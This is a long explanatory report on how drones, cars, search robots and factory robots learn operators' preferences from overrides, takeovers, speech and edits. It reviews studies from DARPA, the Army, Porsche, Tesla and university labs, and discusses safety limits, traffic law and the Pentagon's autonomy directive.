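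The collision-avoidance version used a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive outside a danger zone and zero at its edge. At every moment, the software makes the smallest change to the planned course that keeps

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α(*h*) shrinks to zero as *h* does. Suppose *h* is the distance to the edge in kilometres and α(*h*) is 0.02 × *h* per second. An aircraft 10 kilometres away may approach at up to 200 metres per second, but at 1 kilometre the limit is 20. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second therefore has to start turning away 5 kilometres out. This is a fixed safety rule, so no amount of time saved can outweigh it.

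The researchers compared the waypoint and collision-avoidance versions. With few ships, participants took almost no damage with either. With many ships, damage rose with the waypoint version but stayed low in most flights with collision avoidance. Jimenez Cortes, Coogan and colleagues found that collision avoidance made missions up to 20% longer.

Collision avoidance also failed more often than readers would expect from the phrase "safety assurance". Out of about 27 flights with many ships, ten had unusually high damage scores, at least five of them because the barrier method failed. When danger zones overlap, there may be no course that satisfies every limit. The software then flew on towards the ships, and participants who did not notice and take over suffered damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the design deserves at least as much of the blame because the software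 did not warn participants that it had stopped protecting them.

Participants who experienced these failures said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards. Most of the group said that in real life they would let it handle general navigation but would hesitate to trust it close to enemy ships. This sensible distinction is close to what Lee and See mean by specific trust. However, it comes from interviews after the last flight, and the researchers did not check whether people supervised the aircraft more closely near the ships.

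With many ships, 70% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after using the waypoint version, compared with 44% after using collision avoidance. The questions were different, so the gap may not reflect the familiar loss of awareness when automation does more. One asked how many red targets had appeared. Another, which may have been harder, asked which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships.

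Agbeyibor and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX. They report that the difficulty of the task and the automated pilot's behaviour both had a significant effect on the quality of the teamwork, which they defined to include workload, trust and awareness. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the control station more when there were more ships, but just as much with collision avoidance as without, although many said collision avoidance let them delegate the navigation and concentrate on identifying ships.

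None of the four versions learned from its operator. A few participants in the study had strong views about the search pattern and kept overriding the default for the whole flight, but the software returned to it each time. A system that learned from overrides might have adopted their preferred pattern after a few corrections.

The scoring also contains a hidden preference. The researchers combined damage and time into a single score:

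score = 1 − ½ × (damage / highest damage) − ½ × (time / longest time)

Suppose the waypoint version takes 40% of the highest damage and 60% of the longest time, and collision avoidance takes 10% and 80%. Collision avoidance scores higher, 0.55 to 0.50. If time counts for two thirds of the score instead of half, the waypoint version scores higher, 0.47 to 0.43, and a commander in a hurry might reasonably choose it. The study's conclusion that collision avoidance was more effective overall therefore depends on a trade-off the researchers chose, much like the drone's *w*.

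### The Army's plan to learn from spoken corrections

The Army Research Laboratory proposed to learn this kind of preference directly. *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks* (Hayes and Marge, 2020) describes a ground robot that explores a building while a person elsewhere gives it spoken instructions. The robot could carry out an order such as "go into the room in front of you" in many ways. One person may want it to stop where it can photograph as much of the room as possible, so that they can decide quickly, while another may want several pictures from different angles.

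The laboratory already had results from people talking to robots. In earlier experiments, participants directed a remote robot through unfamiliar rooms, usually while one researcher secretly stood in for its speech software and another for its navigation. This showed that a single instruction can lead to many possible paths, and the team sorted the instructions into eight types. The learning itself was still a plan:

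1. The person gives an instruction, and the robot moves to a position and direction that fit it.
2. If the person says something like "No, robot, do X", the software records a negative reward. "Yes, robot, do Y next" counts as positive.
3. The software adjusts where the robot stops the next time it hears a similar instruction.

Hayes and Marge planned for the robot to learn only where to stop and which way to face, and to ignore preferences about the route, so that it would need less feedback. They intended to test it in simulation first, and to measure how long the task took and how many corrections people gave. They had not decided how to train the algorithm, and they reported no results for it.

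Under this plan, corrections would need no extra equipment or questions, because soldiers already talk to their teammates. But it is hard to tell which orders are corrections. If someone says "go into the room" and then "turn to face the table", the second order may mean that the robot stopped facing the wrong way, or it may just be the next step. A robot that treated every new order as a correction would learn least from the operators who give the most orders. Hayes and Marge proposed to avoid the problem at first by accepting only explicit phrases as corrections, but people are unlikely to keep to them under pressure.

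The laboratory's later work produced results on learning, including GUIDE, which used ratings from untrained adults, and Crowd-PrefRL, which used simulated crowds. Neither tested the robot that Hayes and Marge had planned or involved soldiers on a mission.

### When the experts disagree

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in March 2022, deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its main example is triage, where experienced medics may disagree about which casualties to treat first. When they do, there is no consensus on which to train software, so the programme sets out to measure the attributes behind the decisions of trusted decision-makers, such as their willingness to take risks, and to build software that matches a given person's attributes. For the final test, DARPA proposed to show triage professionals a set of decisions without saying whether a person or a program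 had made them, and to ask which decision-maker they would be willing to delegate to.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues describe one of the programme's systems. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert" (prioritising people by what they deserve). They told a language model which attribute to favour and asked it to choose. To make its choices more reliable, they asked several times and counted each answer as a vote for that choice, or as a vote against it if they had told the model to favour the opposite of the attribute. This made the model's choices match the target attribute more closely.

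The result shows that instructions can steer a model's triage decisions, but not that the model can learn a medic's attributes from the medic's behaviour, since the researchers supplied the attributes. They also scored the model against labelled answers, which is a much weaker test than asking medics whether they would hand over the decision. For a preference learner, the more useful idea is to have a medic answer a set of scenarios before deployment, so that the software starts with an informed prior instead of asking questions during triage.

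Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, raised a more basic objection in The Washington Post when DARPA announced the programme. He argued that people have to settle questions of values, such as whether injured civilians should get lower priority, because a machine will not work them out. Matching the software to a trusted medic does not answer the objection, because somebody still has to choose the medic. The medic may also have attributes that the software should not copy. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A medic who favours their own side has a preference in the sense used in reward learning, but the software should ignore that preference and treat the Convention as a fixed limit.

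### Why a military team is a hard place to learn

Lost communications make the absence of a takeover ambiguous, because the operator may have been unable to intervene. In the earlier example, each moment without a takeover by an attentive operator multiplied the odds that the drone's behaviour was acceptable by about 5. If the link is down half the time, the correct multiplier is only 1.6. After three such moments, a drone that ignored the outages would have raised its estimate of the odds more than a hundredfold instead of fourfold. It can avoid this error by recording the state of the link and learning nothing while it is down. A weak link is harder to handle because it can also delay a takeover, so that the drone connects the correction with the wrong action.

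Crews also rotate. Jensen expects dozens of people to interact with a single drone over a day, with one pilot handing it to another in flight, so any learned preferences would have to move with the pilot between aircraft. Even then, personalisation could confuse everyone else. Jensen pointed out that if 150 aircraft fly a mission together, all their crews need to know that the drones will stay in their assigned airspace. Crews can learn one standard way of flying much more easily than a different one for each pilot.

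The situations that matter most are also rare. If a particular emergency comes up once in 200 flights and a pilot makes 100 flights a year, there is a 61% chance that the drone will get no example from that pilot in a year. Simulators can fill the gap. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall recommends simulators and exercises for building trust. Helfrich said the drones behaved in flight as they had in simulation. That is encouraging about the aircraft, but pilots may accept risks in a simulator that they would refuse in combat.

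Unlike the search drone, a military drone faces an opponent who can exploit what it learns. If the drone learns that its pilot always turns back at a certain kind of threat, an enemy who notices the habit can fake that threat to make the drone turn back. The enemy could also use false alarms to shape what the drone learns, because each time the pilot pulls the drone back, it looks like evidence that the pilot is cautious, just as a nervous operator's scares did. These dangers follow from how the methods work, but nobody has publicly tested them on a military preference learner. Designers can reduce the damage by limiting how much a preference weight can change and by having someone review each change after the flight.

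Pilots may also override a drone because it surprised them. An article in War on the Rocks argues that guidance that treats every unexpected act as an error wastes much of the value of autonomous systems. It calls for a manual on how operators should judge such acts and which ones they are responsible for. Without such a manual, a drone that learned from overrides would probably learn to do what pilots already expect, even when it had found a better option.

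### Human judgment over the use of force

Directive 3000.09 (reissued in January 2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every action, and what is appropriate depends on the system and the circumstances. It also bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lose their communications link from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

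This limits what a machine should learn from its operator. A drone could learn how far from the fighter a pilot likes it to fly, or how often to send updates. But each of an operator's past decisions about force was a judgment about a particular situation, and a prediction of what the operator would have decided is not the operator's judgment. A learned preference should therefore never substitute for permission to attack, however accurate its predictions are.

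The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback about the state of the system, and new testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests. Both requirements are hard to meet when software adjusts itself during a mission, and much easier to meet when it learns between missions. Learning between missions also led to a lower workload for people in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Engineers could test the whole range of a setting in advance, such as a distance of 2 to 5 kilometres from the fighter, and let the software learn each pilot's choice only within that range.

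## How do cars learn how people want to be driven?

A commuter may drive the same road several hundred times a year, which gives a car far more chances to learn than a military drone gets with its pilot. What the car can learn depends on whether the person is supervising it, riding in it or helping it from an office.

| Role | Feedback they can give | How fast | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
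| Driver supervising assisted driving | Pedal presses, steering, changes to the set speed | Usually within seconds | The reason |
| Passenger in a driverless car | Spoken requests, ratings | Seconds for a request, minutes for a rating after the ride | Discomfort they don't mention |
| Remote worker helping a fleet | Answers to a car's question, or a suggested path | Only after the car asks, often when it has already stopped | How the ride feels |

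Supervising drivers can respond quickly. A review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), cites 1,143 takeovers in which the average response time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Drivers take longer when nothing is urgent, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which unhurried takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Researchers usually time these responses from when the car asks the driver to take over. In everyday driving, drivers start most takeovers themselves, so nobody knows exactly when they became dissatisfied.

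Passengers in automated cars have no pedals with which to show how they want to be driven, so researchers have looked for other signals. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people continuously rated their comfort in an automated car. Their faces did not reveal when they felt unsafe, but the researchers could predict comfort from the car's motion and the passengers' skin conductance. Asking passengers is simpler. In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) developed an app that lets passengers rate their own state during the ride, and ran field studies with 144 people in real traffic.

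A remote worker sees the road through the car's cameras but doesn't feel the car brake. When the worker decides whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry, the decision is closer to an order than a preference. Remote workers can help cars that are stuck, but they are a poor source of information about comfort.

### What a driving preference consists of

A driving style is mostly a set of measurable habits, such as how fast someone drives, how closely they follow, how early and hard they brake, how often they change lanes, and how small a gap they will accept when merging. Researchers usually measure following distance as time headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed. A car travelling 45 metres behind another at 30 metres per second has a headway of 1.5 seconds.

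The drone's reward was a weighted sum in which less risk was always better. That form doesn't suit headway, because hardly anyone wants to follow as closely as possible or as far back as possible. A designer can instead penalise the difference from a preferred value:

reward = −4 × (headway − preferred headway)²

Suppose the car follows with a headway of 1.2 seconds, and the driver brakes until it is 1.8. If the driver prefers 2.0 seconds, the rewards are −2.56 for the car's choice and −0.16 for the driver's. The Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 then gives a 92% chance that the driver would choose the longer headway. If the driver prefers 1.2 seconds, the chance is 19%. Braking therefore multiplies the odds that the driver prefers 2.0 seconds rather than 1.2 by about 4.8. The car can learn preferred speeds, braking and merging gaps in the same way, although each extra feature requires more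 evidence.

This calculation assumes that the driver braked because of the gap. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), Schwager, Grimm and other Porsche engineers checked how often takeovers reflect preferences. They lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting in Germany. The cars controlled their own speed while the drivers steered. After each intervention, drivers recorded a voice note giving the reason. The 17 drivers with usable data intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, or once every 1.7 minutes.

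Personal preference explained 54% of the interventions, with all drivers weighted equally. Another 28% were for situations the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights, and 12% corrected sensor or map errors. About 2% were accidental. A car that treated every intervention as a preference would be wrong nearly half the time. Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system, but the link was significant only for interventions in situations the system was meant to handle.

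Preferences also varied by person and place. Six drivers made more than 80% of the interventions that delayed slowing for a lower speed limit. The Porsche team analyzed the recordings further and found that people kept intervening at a few particular curves but not at every similar one. Using one preferred cornering speed per driver would not account for this difference between curves.

Wang and Zhou studied a much larger sample of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. They analysed driver behaviour in only 6,206 of these, excluding takeovers where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, or where the context was unclear. In two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance switched off. A system that learns from takeovers should therefore treat the first touch of a pedal or the wheel as the moment the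 driver objected.

Wang and Zhou also show that takeovers can reveal a fault in how the car follows other vehicles. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of the assisted driving before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted. This suggests that some drivers take over because the car brakes too late, which a designer could fix for everyone.

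### Do people want a car that drives like them?

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) is the classic evidence against having a car record and copy its owner's driving, an approach that could avoid the problem of interpreting takeovers. In the study, 15 students drove in a simulator and returned later to ride in four simulated automated cars. One replayed the student's own driving, one drove aggressively, one defensively, and one copied another student. The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs.

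In a simulator study by Basu and colleagues, students preferred, on average, a more defensive driving style than their own, though the difference was clear in only two of the four tasks. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The researchers concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The students could choose among only four styles, and the simulator was a projection screen with no sense of motion.

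In a newer experiment at DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre, 14 people drove a moving simulator and then adjusted its automated driving themselves (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*). With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. The slower speed and larger gaps support Basu and colleagues. The lane position is weaker evidence, because participants could not adjust it and it may reflect how the software steers.

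Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, got a different result on a real German motorway. They asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive normally, then to demonstrate how they would want an automated car to drive. The two styles did not differ significantly. The participants then rode in a car that drove defensively. They understood it to be automated, though a safety driver controlled it about a quarter of the time. Participants whose style was similar to the car's found it more comfortable than did those who drove more aggressively, but the two groups felt equally safe.

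The demonstrations may be a poor test, because a person at the wheel still feels in control. Participants rated their own driving as sportier when they imagined watching it from the passenger seat. The comfort ratings are a better challenge to Basu and colleagues, since they suggest a car can be too cautious for some people. But only three of the 42 participants drove aggressively, and 26 named the defensive style as one they would want.

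Other studies differ on whether people want a car to drive as they do. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study, most people preferred a passive style and only some preferred their own. In research at the University of Leeds, Peng found that both thrill-seekers and cautious people were most comfortable with a defensive style, but that matching a person's usual speed might still help. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, read the earlier literature as favouring cars that copy their drivers.

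A designer should therefore start with a fairly defensive car and learn from people's reactions to being driven. A recording of someone's manual driving can still be a useful reference point. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes software that learns a person's driving style and can then drive more or less aggressively than that person does.

### Learning a speed for every bend

Porsche's engineers followed up their commuter study with a system that learns from interventions. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, store a planned speed for each point on a familiar route. After each drive, the software changes the plan wherever the driver used a pedal:

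1. It extends the intervention backwards by half its length, up to the equivalent of three seconds, because drivers react late.
2. It adjusts the extended section so that the speed doesn't jump where it begins.
3. It averages the driver's speed with the planned speed, because people tend to overcorrect, and smooths the result.

Suppose the car plans to take a bend at 60 km/h and the driver speeds up to 70. On the next drive the car plans 65. If the driver again speeds up to 70, the car plans 67.5 on the following drive. If the driver instead changes the set speed with the control lever, the software copies the new speed without averaging.

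The team tested the system on 43 regular users of driver assistance. In a moving simulator, each person drove a 4.5-kilometre country road with the ordinary system and then with the learning one.

| | Ordinary system | Learning system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall satisfaction (1–5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
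| Share of time using a pedal to intervene | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

These are large improvements, and 34 of the 43 drivers were more satisfied overall with the learning system. But everyone used it second, when they knew the road better. The fall in set-speed changes also comes partly from how the researchers counted them. If a driver had added 5 km/h on a straight, the learning system repeated the change on the next drive and the researchers no longer counted it. A car that only remembered its set speeds would show much the same fall. The fall in pedal use is better evidence that the car had learned something harder to express as a setting.

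In interviews, drivers said they were confused that the display could show a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something it had learned. Several gave the ordinary system a higher overall rating for this reason, even though they preferred the learning system's speeds. Drivers also found it hard to undo what the software learned from accidental pedal presses. The engineers propose sorting interventions by cause and having the software learn only from those that a driver repeats over several drives. They have not yet tested the complete system in a real car, and the simulator study did not measure safety.

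### Asking the car out loud

Speech lets people explain what they want without taking over the driving. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Lexus on a test track. A passenger could say "go faster" or something vaguer, such as "I feel uncomfortable". Software turned the speech into text, and a model that processes both text and images used it, along with a view of the road, to set six numbers that control how sharply the car accelerates and steers. The system also retrieved similar past requests by the same person and their feedback after those trips.

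Seven people aged 23 to 30 each gave at least five instructions for accelerating, changing lanes and turning left. For each instruction, they took one trip with the new system and one with fixed settings, without knowing which was which. A human sat in the driver's seat throughout.

| Type of instruction | Takeover rate, fixed settings | Takeover rate, spoken instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 19.4% | 5.6% |
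| Moderately direct | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Indirect | 36.1% | 8.3% |

These percentages match 24 takeovers in 105 trips with the fixed settings and 7 in 105 with spoken instructions. Participants also thought the new system fit their preferences better and was more reliable. In a smaller test with three people, the takeover rate was 6.7% with the memory of past requests and 24.4% without it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the memory.

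However, the car with fixed settings could not respond to the instruction. Someone who asks a car to hurry and feels no change has an obvious reason to take over. It would have been fairer to compare the language model with a dial marked "slower" and "faster", which costs much less and responds at once. The model took between 1.6 and 2 seconds to respond, which is too slow for an emergency.

The car turned left more smoothly than with the fixed settings, but it changed lanes with more abrupt acceleration and less time to collision, meaning how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. That time was 2.15 seconds during lane changes, compared with 2.44 for the fixed settings. Both were above the researchers' danger threshold of 1.5 seconds, but the track had only one other vehicle, so the test provides little evidence about busy roads.

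The same idea works with more capable driving software, at least in simulation. In *Drive My Way* (2026), software drove faster and followed more closely when told to be aggressive, and people who watched the simulated drives rated it above a version without style control. However, a following distance that looks reasonable on video may feel alarming from the front seat.

### What cars on sale do

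Cars on sale mostly let the driver choose a style from a menu. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes five speed profiles for the company's assisted-driving software:

- Sloth, the default, keeps below the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes.
- Standard matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
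- Mad Max drives faster still.

The car remembers each driver's chosen profile. This is personalisation, but it relies on the driver learning which profile suits them. In an earlier version, Tesla let drivers set the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit. According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, the profile now determines this, and more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed. According to the same notes, the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. The available profiles also differ by country. In June 2026, The Driven listed four profiles in the Australian version, without Mad Max.

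The production system in Porsche's studies sets its speed to the legal limit, and the driver can add or subtract a few km/h. It discards this change at the next speed limit and doesn't save it for the next drive.

Manufacturers can also learn from all of their customers at once. In 2023, Tesla began inviting drivers to send an anonymous voice message after an intervention. These messages resemble the notes that Porsche's commuters recorded, but because they are anonymous, Tesla can only use them to improve the software for everyone, not to tailor a car to its driver. Pooling feedback works well for fixing faults such as late braking, but using it to set preferences would move every car towards what the most frequent complainers want.

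Regulators have acted when a profile broke the law. In 2021, Tesla offered profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and the last two could roll through stop signs, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature in early 2022, after meetings with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA also questioned the company about the Mad Max profile in October 2025. A year later, it was reviewing a petition over claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The case covers about 1,000 vehicles and is not specifically about profiles.

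### The law and the people outside the car

Many drivers want their car to break the speed limit, and a system that learned this preference faithfully would speed. In Porsche's commuter study, the most common type of preference was for a different speed on a straight road, and about 85% of these interventions took the car above the limit.

Even a wish for a gentler ride can conflict with the law. One of the commuters wanted the car to brake later and more smoothly for a lower limit, but it can't do both and still obey the sign. Slowing from 100 to 70 km/h at a gentle 1 metre per second squared takes 197 metres. If the car starts braking at that rate only 100 metres before the sign, it will pass the sign at 86 km/h.

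People may also dislike lawful driving because they don't know the rules. In the study by Vasile and colleagues, the car overtook on the right only where German law allowed it, but most participants did not know when this was legal. Those who had rejected the car's style gave these manoeuvres an average safety rating of 0.45, where 0 is neutral and 3 is the best score. A car that learned from these ratings would stop making a legal manoeuvre, when a message on the display explaining the rule might have been enough.

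Cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers have no way to give the car feedback. Suppose a car merges into a small gap, saving its passenger five seconds but forcing the driver behind to brake hard. The passenger rates the ride highly, and the software gets no rating from the driver who had to brake. The rules for settling disagreements between teammates don't help here, because they only count people whose preferences the machine has learned. Passengers do sometimes care about other people, or at least about avoiding collisions with them. In the study of facial expressions, comfort generally rose after the car had stopped for a pedestrian. But a passenger is unlikely to notice most of the inconvenience the car causes others.

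Designers therefore have to put other people's interests into the software themselves. They can use the car's sensors to measure how closely it passes cyclists and how hard it makes others brake, and ask cyclists and residents what they find acceptable. The resulting limits or weights must stay outside the part of the software that learns from the occupant. Otherwise, every passenger who prefers the quick merge would reduce the weight the software gives to the interests of the driver behind.

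Such limits still leave room for personal taste. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a headway of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. In the earlier example, a driver who prefers 1.2 seconds would get 1.6, while one who prefers 2.0 would get 2.0. Vasile and colleagues ask how an automated car could suit aggressive drivers without breaking traffic rules. Part of the answer may be to take roundabouts faster, which a car can often do legally. Porsche's commuters wanted this in about a third of their corrections to the car's speed for curves, turns and roundabouts.

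Designers can limit spoken requests too. The software in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) turns whatever a taxi passenger says into one of three instructions: drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. It asks the passenger to confirm before it acts. This prevents misunderstandings, but "drive faster" still needs a fixed upper limit.

A fixed limit also works only if the car knows what the limit is. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests of Tesla's software by a Belgian road-safety group. The car displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones tested, and in 55% of them it averaged 44 km/h. On streets where cyclists have priority, it repeatedly tried to overtake them illegally, and the supervising driver sometimes had to stop it. The group said this happened because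 the software failed to recognise the rules of those streets or respond to them properly. A calmer profile can't reliably fix such errors, because even a car told to stay below the limit may speed if it has the limit wrong.

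## How do search robots and factory robots learn from the people beside them?

Search robots and factory robots can't count on much feedback from the people beside them. A commuter's car can learn from hundreds of drives along the same road, but a search team gets far less repetition because the next missing person will be somewhere else, in different weather and lost for a different reason. A factory robot may repeat the same job all day, but the person working within arm's reach of it has their own job to do. Researchers have tried quite different ways of helping robots learn from so little feedback.

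### Telling a drone where to look

Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, describe a system from the University of Colorado Boulder called RINAO. The operator marks a few hints on a tablet map, and the software combines them with existing map data to score every part of the search area. It works as follows:

1. The software divides the area into squares, which were 100 metres wide in the evaluation. It measures how close each square is to roads, trails, buildings, streams and gullies, lakes, and tree cover. A square on a trail gets a 1 for "trail", one 100 metres away gets 0.37, and one 200 metres away gets 0.14.
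2. The operator can outline an area and attach an instruction, such as "go north of the meadow". This adds a new feature, which is the probability that "north of the meadow" describes a given square.
3. Each feature has a weight, and a square's score is the weighted sum of its features. The prior for a map feature is centred on 0 and very uncertain. An instruction starts at 1.5, and anything the operator marks as a priority starts at 6, with less uncertainty.
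4. The operator taps places the drone should visit or avoid. By Bayesian updating, the software finds the weights that best fit both the taps and the priors.
5. The tablet shows the scores as circles of different sizes. The operator can change the inputs and look again before passing the scores to the software that plans the flight.

The fourth step uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the tapped place with one that scores zero, so a place with a score of 3 would get a "visit" tap 95% of the time. RINAO also assumes that one tap in ten is the wrong way round, which lowers the figure to 86% and stops a single slip from changing the weights too much.

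Suppose an operator has made trails a priority, then taps "avoid" on a lakeside trail. The software mostly changes the weight for lakes, because its estimate of that weight was less certain. That one tap lowers the score of every lakeshore on the map, which is why a few inputs can cover 39 square kilometres.

RINAO turns each no-fly area into a high-priority instruction to stay outside. That instruction is only another weight in the score, so the flight planner has to enforce the boundary as a fixed limit.

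### What ten rescuers made of it

Ray and colleagues tested RINAO with ten public-safety experts, who had a median of 13.5 years' experience. Each expert received the same realistic scenario, a search for an overdue backpacker near Brainard Lake in Colorado, with orders to sweep the southern valley quickly. The test did not involve flying a drone. After entering their hints, the experts drew flight paths on the map, and the researchers used the paths to train an older method that learns weights from demonstrations.

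| | RINAO | Learning from drawn paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the features experts listed and ranked themselves (0–1) | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Match with their ranking of features from a set list (0–1) | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Score of their best paths, relative to the software's own (0–1) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Agreement with their choices between pairs of paths | 57% | 49% |
| Error in rating 21 places (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 |
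| Computing time | 1.7 seconds | 14.0 seconds |

RINAO was much faster, but neither method predicted the experts' preferences very well. Tossing a coin between the two paths in each pair would have matched at most about half of the experts' choices. RINAO's clearest advantage was in rating places, but that measure weights each error by the method's own uncertainty estimate. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may come from how the two methods estimate uncertainty. The experts could also revise their inputs after looking at RINAO's map, and one did so 17 times, while the older method used only the paths they drew afterwards.

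On average, RINAO used 1.6% as many map points as the older method. This overstates the saving in effort, because one finger stroke can draw a path with many points. Still, experts found paths hard to provide, and one said it was difficult to commit to a single route. The amount of input also varied widely. One expert gave one instruction, two priorities and six points, while another gave nine instructions, ten priorities and 190 points.

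The experts gave RINAO an average usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 or more counts as above average. One said it let them be "more of a searcher than a pilot". However, they were least positive about how confident they felt using it, and most had under an hour's practice. *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that passed the operator's inputs to a search planner. The obvious next test is to fly a drone with the current version and see whether it finds people sooner.

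### Correcting a plan instead of judging it

A scientist planning a survey for an underwater robot faces a similar problem, with more time to solve it. The route has to pass through interesting water without running aground or surfacing under a ship. Somers and Hollinger, in *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, had software propose a route and a person improve it by moving one point. The software then updates its weights:

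new weights = old weights + learning rate × (features of edited route − features of proposed route)

Suppose the weights are 10 for information and −10 for risk. The scientist moves a point, which adds 0.5 to the information collected and 0.1 to the risk. With a learning rate of 10, the new weights are 15 and −9. The software has learned that this scientist will accept some risk for better data, and it will use the new weights in its next proposal.

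The basic method treats every edit as an improvement, so one careless edit can undo several good ones. Somers and Hollinger therefore kept all the earlier estimates of each weight and used the centre of their distribution, or the median when there were only a few. For successive estimates of 28, 31, 29 and −40, the median is 28.5, while the basic method would use −40.

In 20 trials of 16 edits each, the new method stayed closer to the correct weights than the basic one, and it generally needed 10 to 15 edits to learn them. The researchers had chosen the weights and used them to colour the map, so the person's job was to route the robot through the best-coloured areas, not to express a preference. The trials show that the software can recover a known trade-off from imperfect edits, but not that scientists' own trade-offs are this simple.

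The researchers also taught the software to prefer deep, cool water and sent a robot across an inlet of a Californian reservoir. The ratio between depth and temperature along its route was −2.48, almost exactly the −2.47 the software had learned. When they aimed for a depth of 6 metres and a temperature of 27°C, the software learned a ratio of 2.56, but its route had a ratio of only 1.56. A route planned by a person had a ratio of 1.50, so the lake was probably the obstacle. Deep water there tends to be cold, and no route can vary depth and temperature independently. Only the researchers taught the software, and they tested the robot in only one lake.

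Editing a plan is probably easier than rating behaviour. People can rarely find the best route through a complicated area, but they can often see how to improve a given one. An edit also shows which way to change the route, whereas a rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't show what was wrong. The person compares the new route with the current one, so they don't have to apply a numerical scale consistently over time, as the raters in GUIDE did. Survey planners already adjust waypoints as part of their work, so giving this feedback takes little extra effort.

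Edits can also contain errors. In *Human–robot planning and learning for marine data collection* (2015), Somers and Hollinger suggest that people look at the points of a route and neglect the lines between them, so an edit meant to reduce risk may increase it. People may also stay close to whatever the software proposed, so the software never learns about a completely different route they would have preferred. A related thesis, *Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy*, tried rating and ranking questions as a simpler alternative to edits. Both approaches learned the preferences accurately in simulated lake surveys, but only the edits had a field trial. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* (2024) extends the idea to changes suggested by several supervisors, again in simulation.

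### When is it worth teaching a robot?

On a production line, a person can teach the robot, answer a question about how they want something done, or do the job themselves. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces COIL, a planner designed to choose among these options to minimize the person's total burden.

COIL uses the mathematics of a logistics problem, in which a company deciding where to build warehouses weighs the fixed cost of each one against the cost of serving customers from it. A lesson is like a warehouse because it takes a lot of effort once and then serves every similar object. In one set of experiments, the researchers assigned a penalty of 80 to the person handling an object, 100 to a lesson, 20 to a question about preferences and 10 to the robot handling an object.

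| Identical mugs to come | Person handles them all | Teach the robot, ask once, let it handle them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 130 |
| 2 | 160 | 140 |
| 3 | 240 | 150 |

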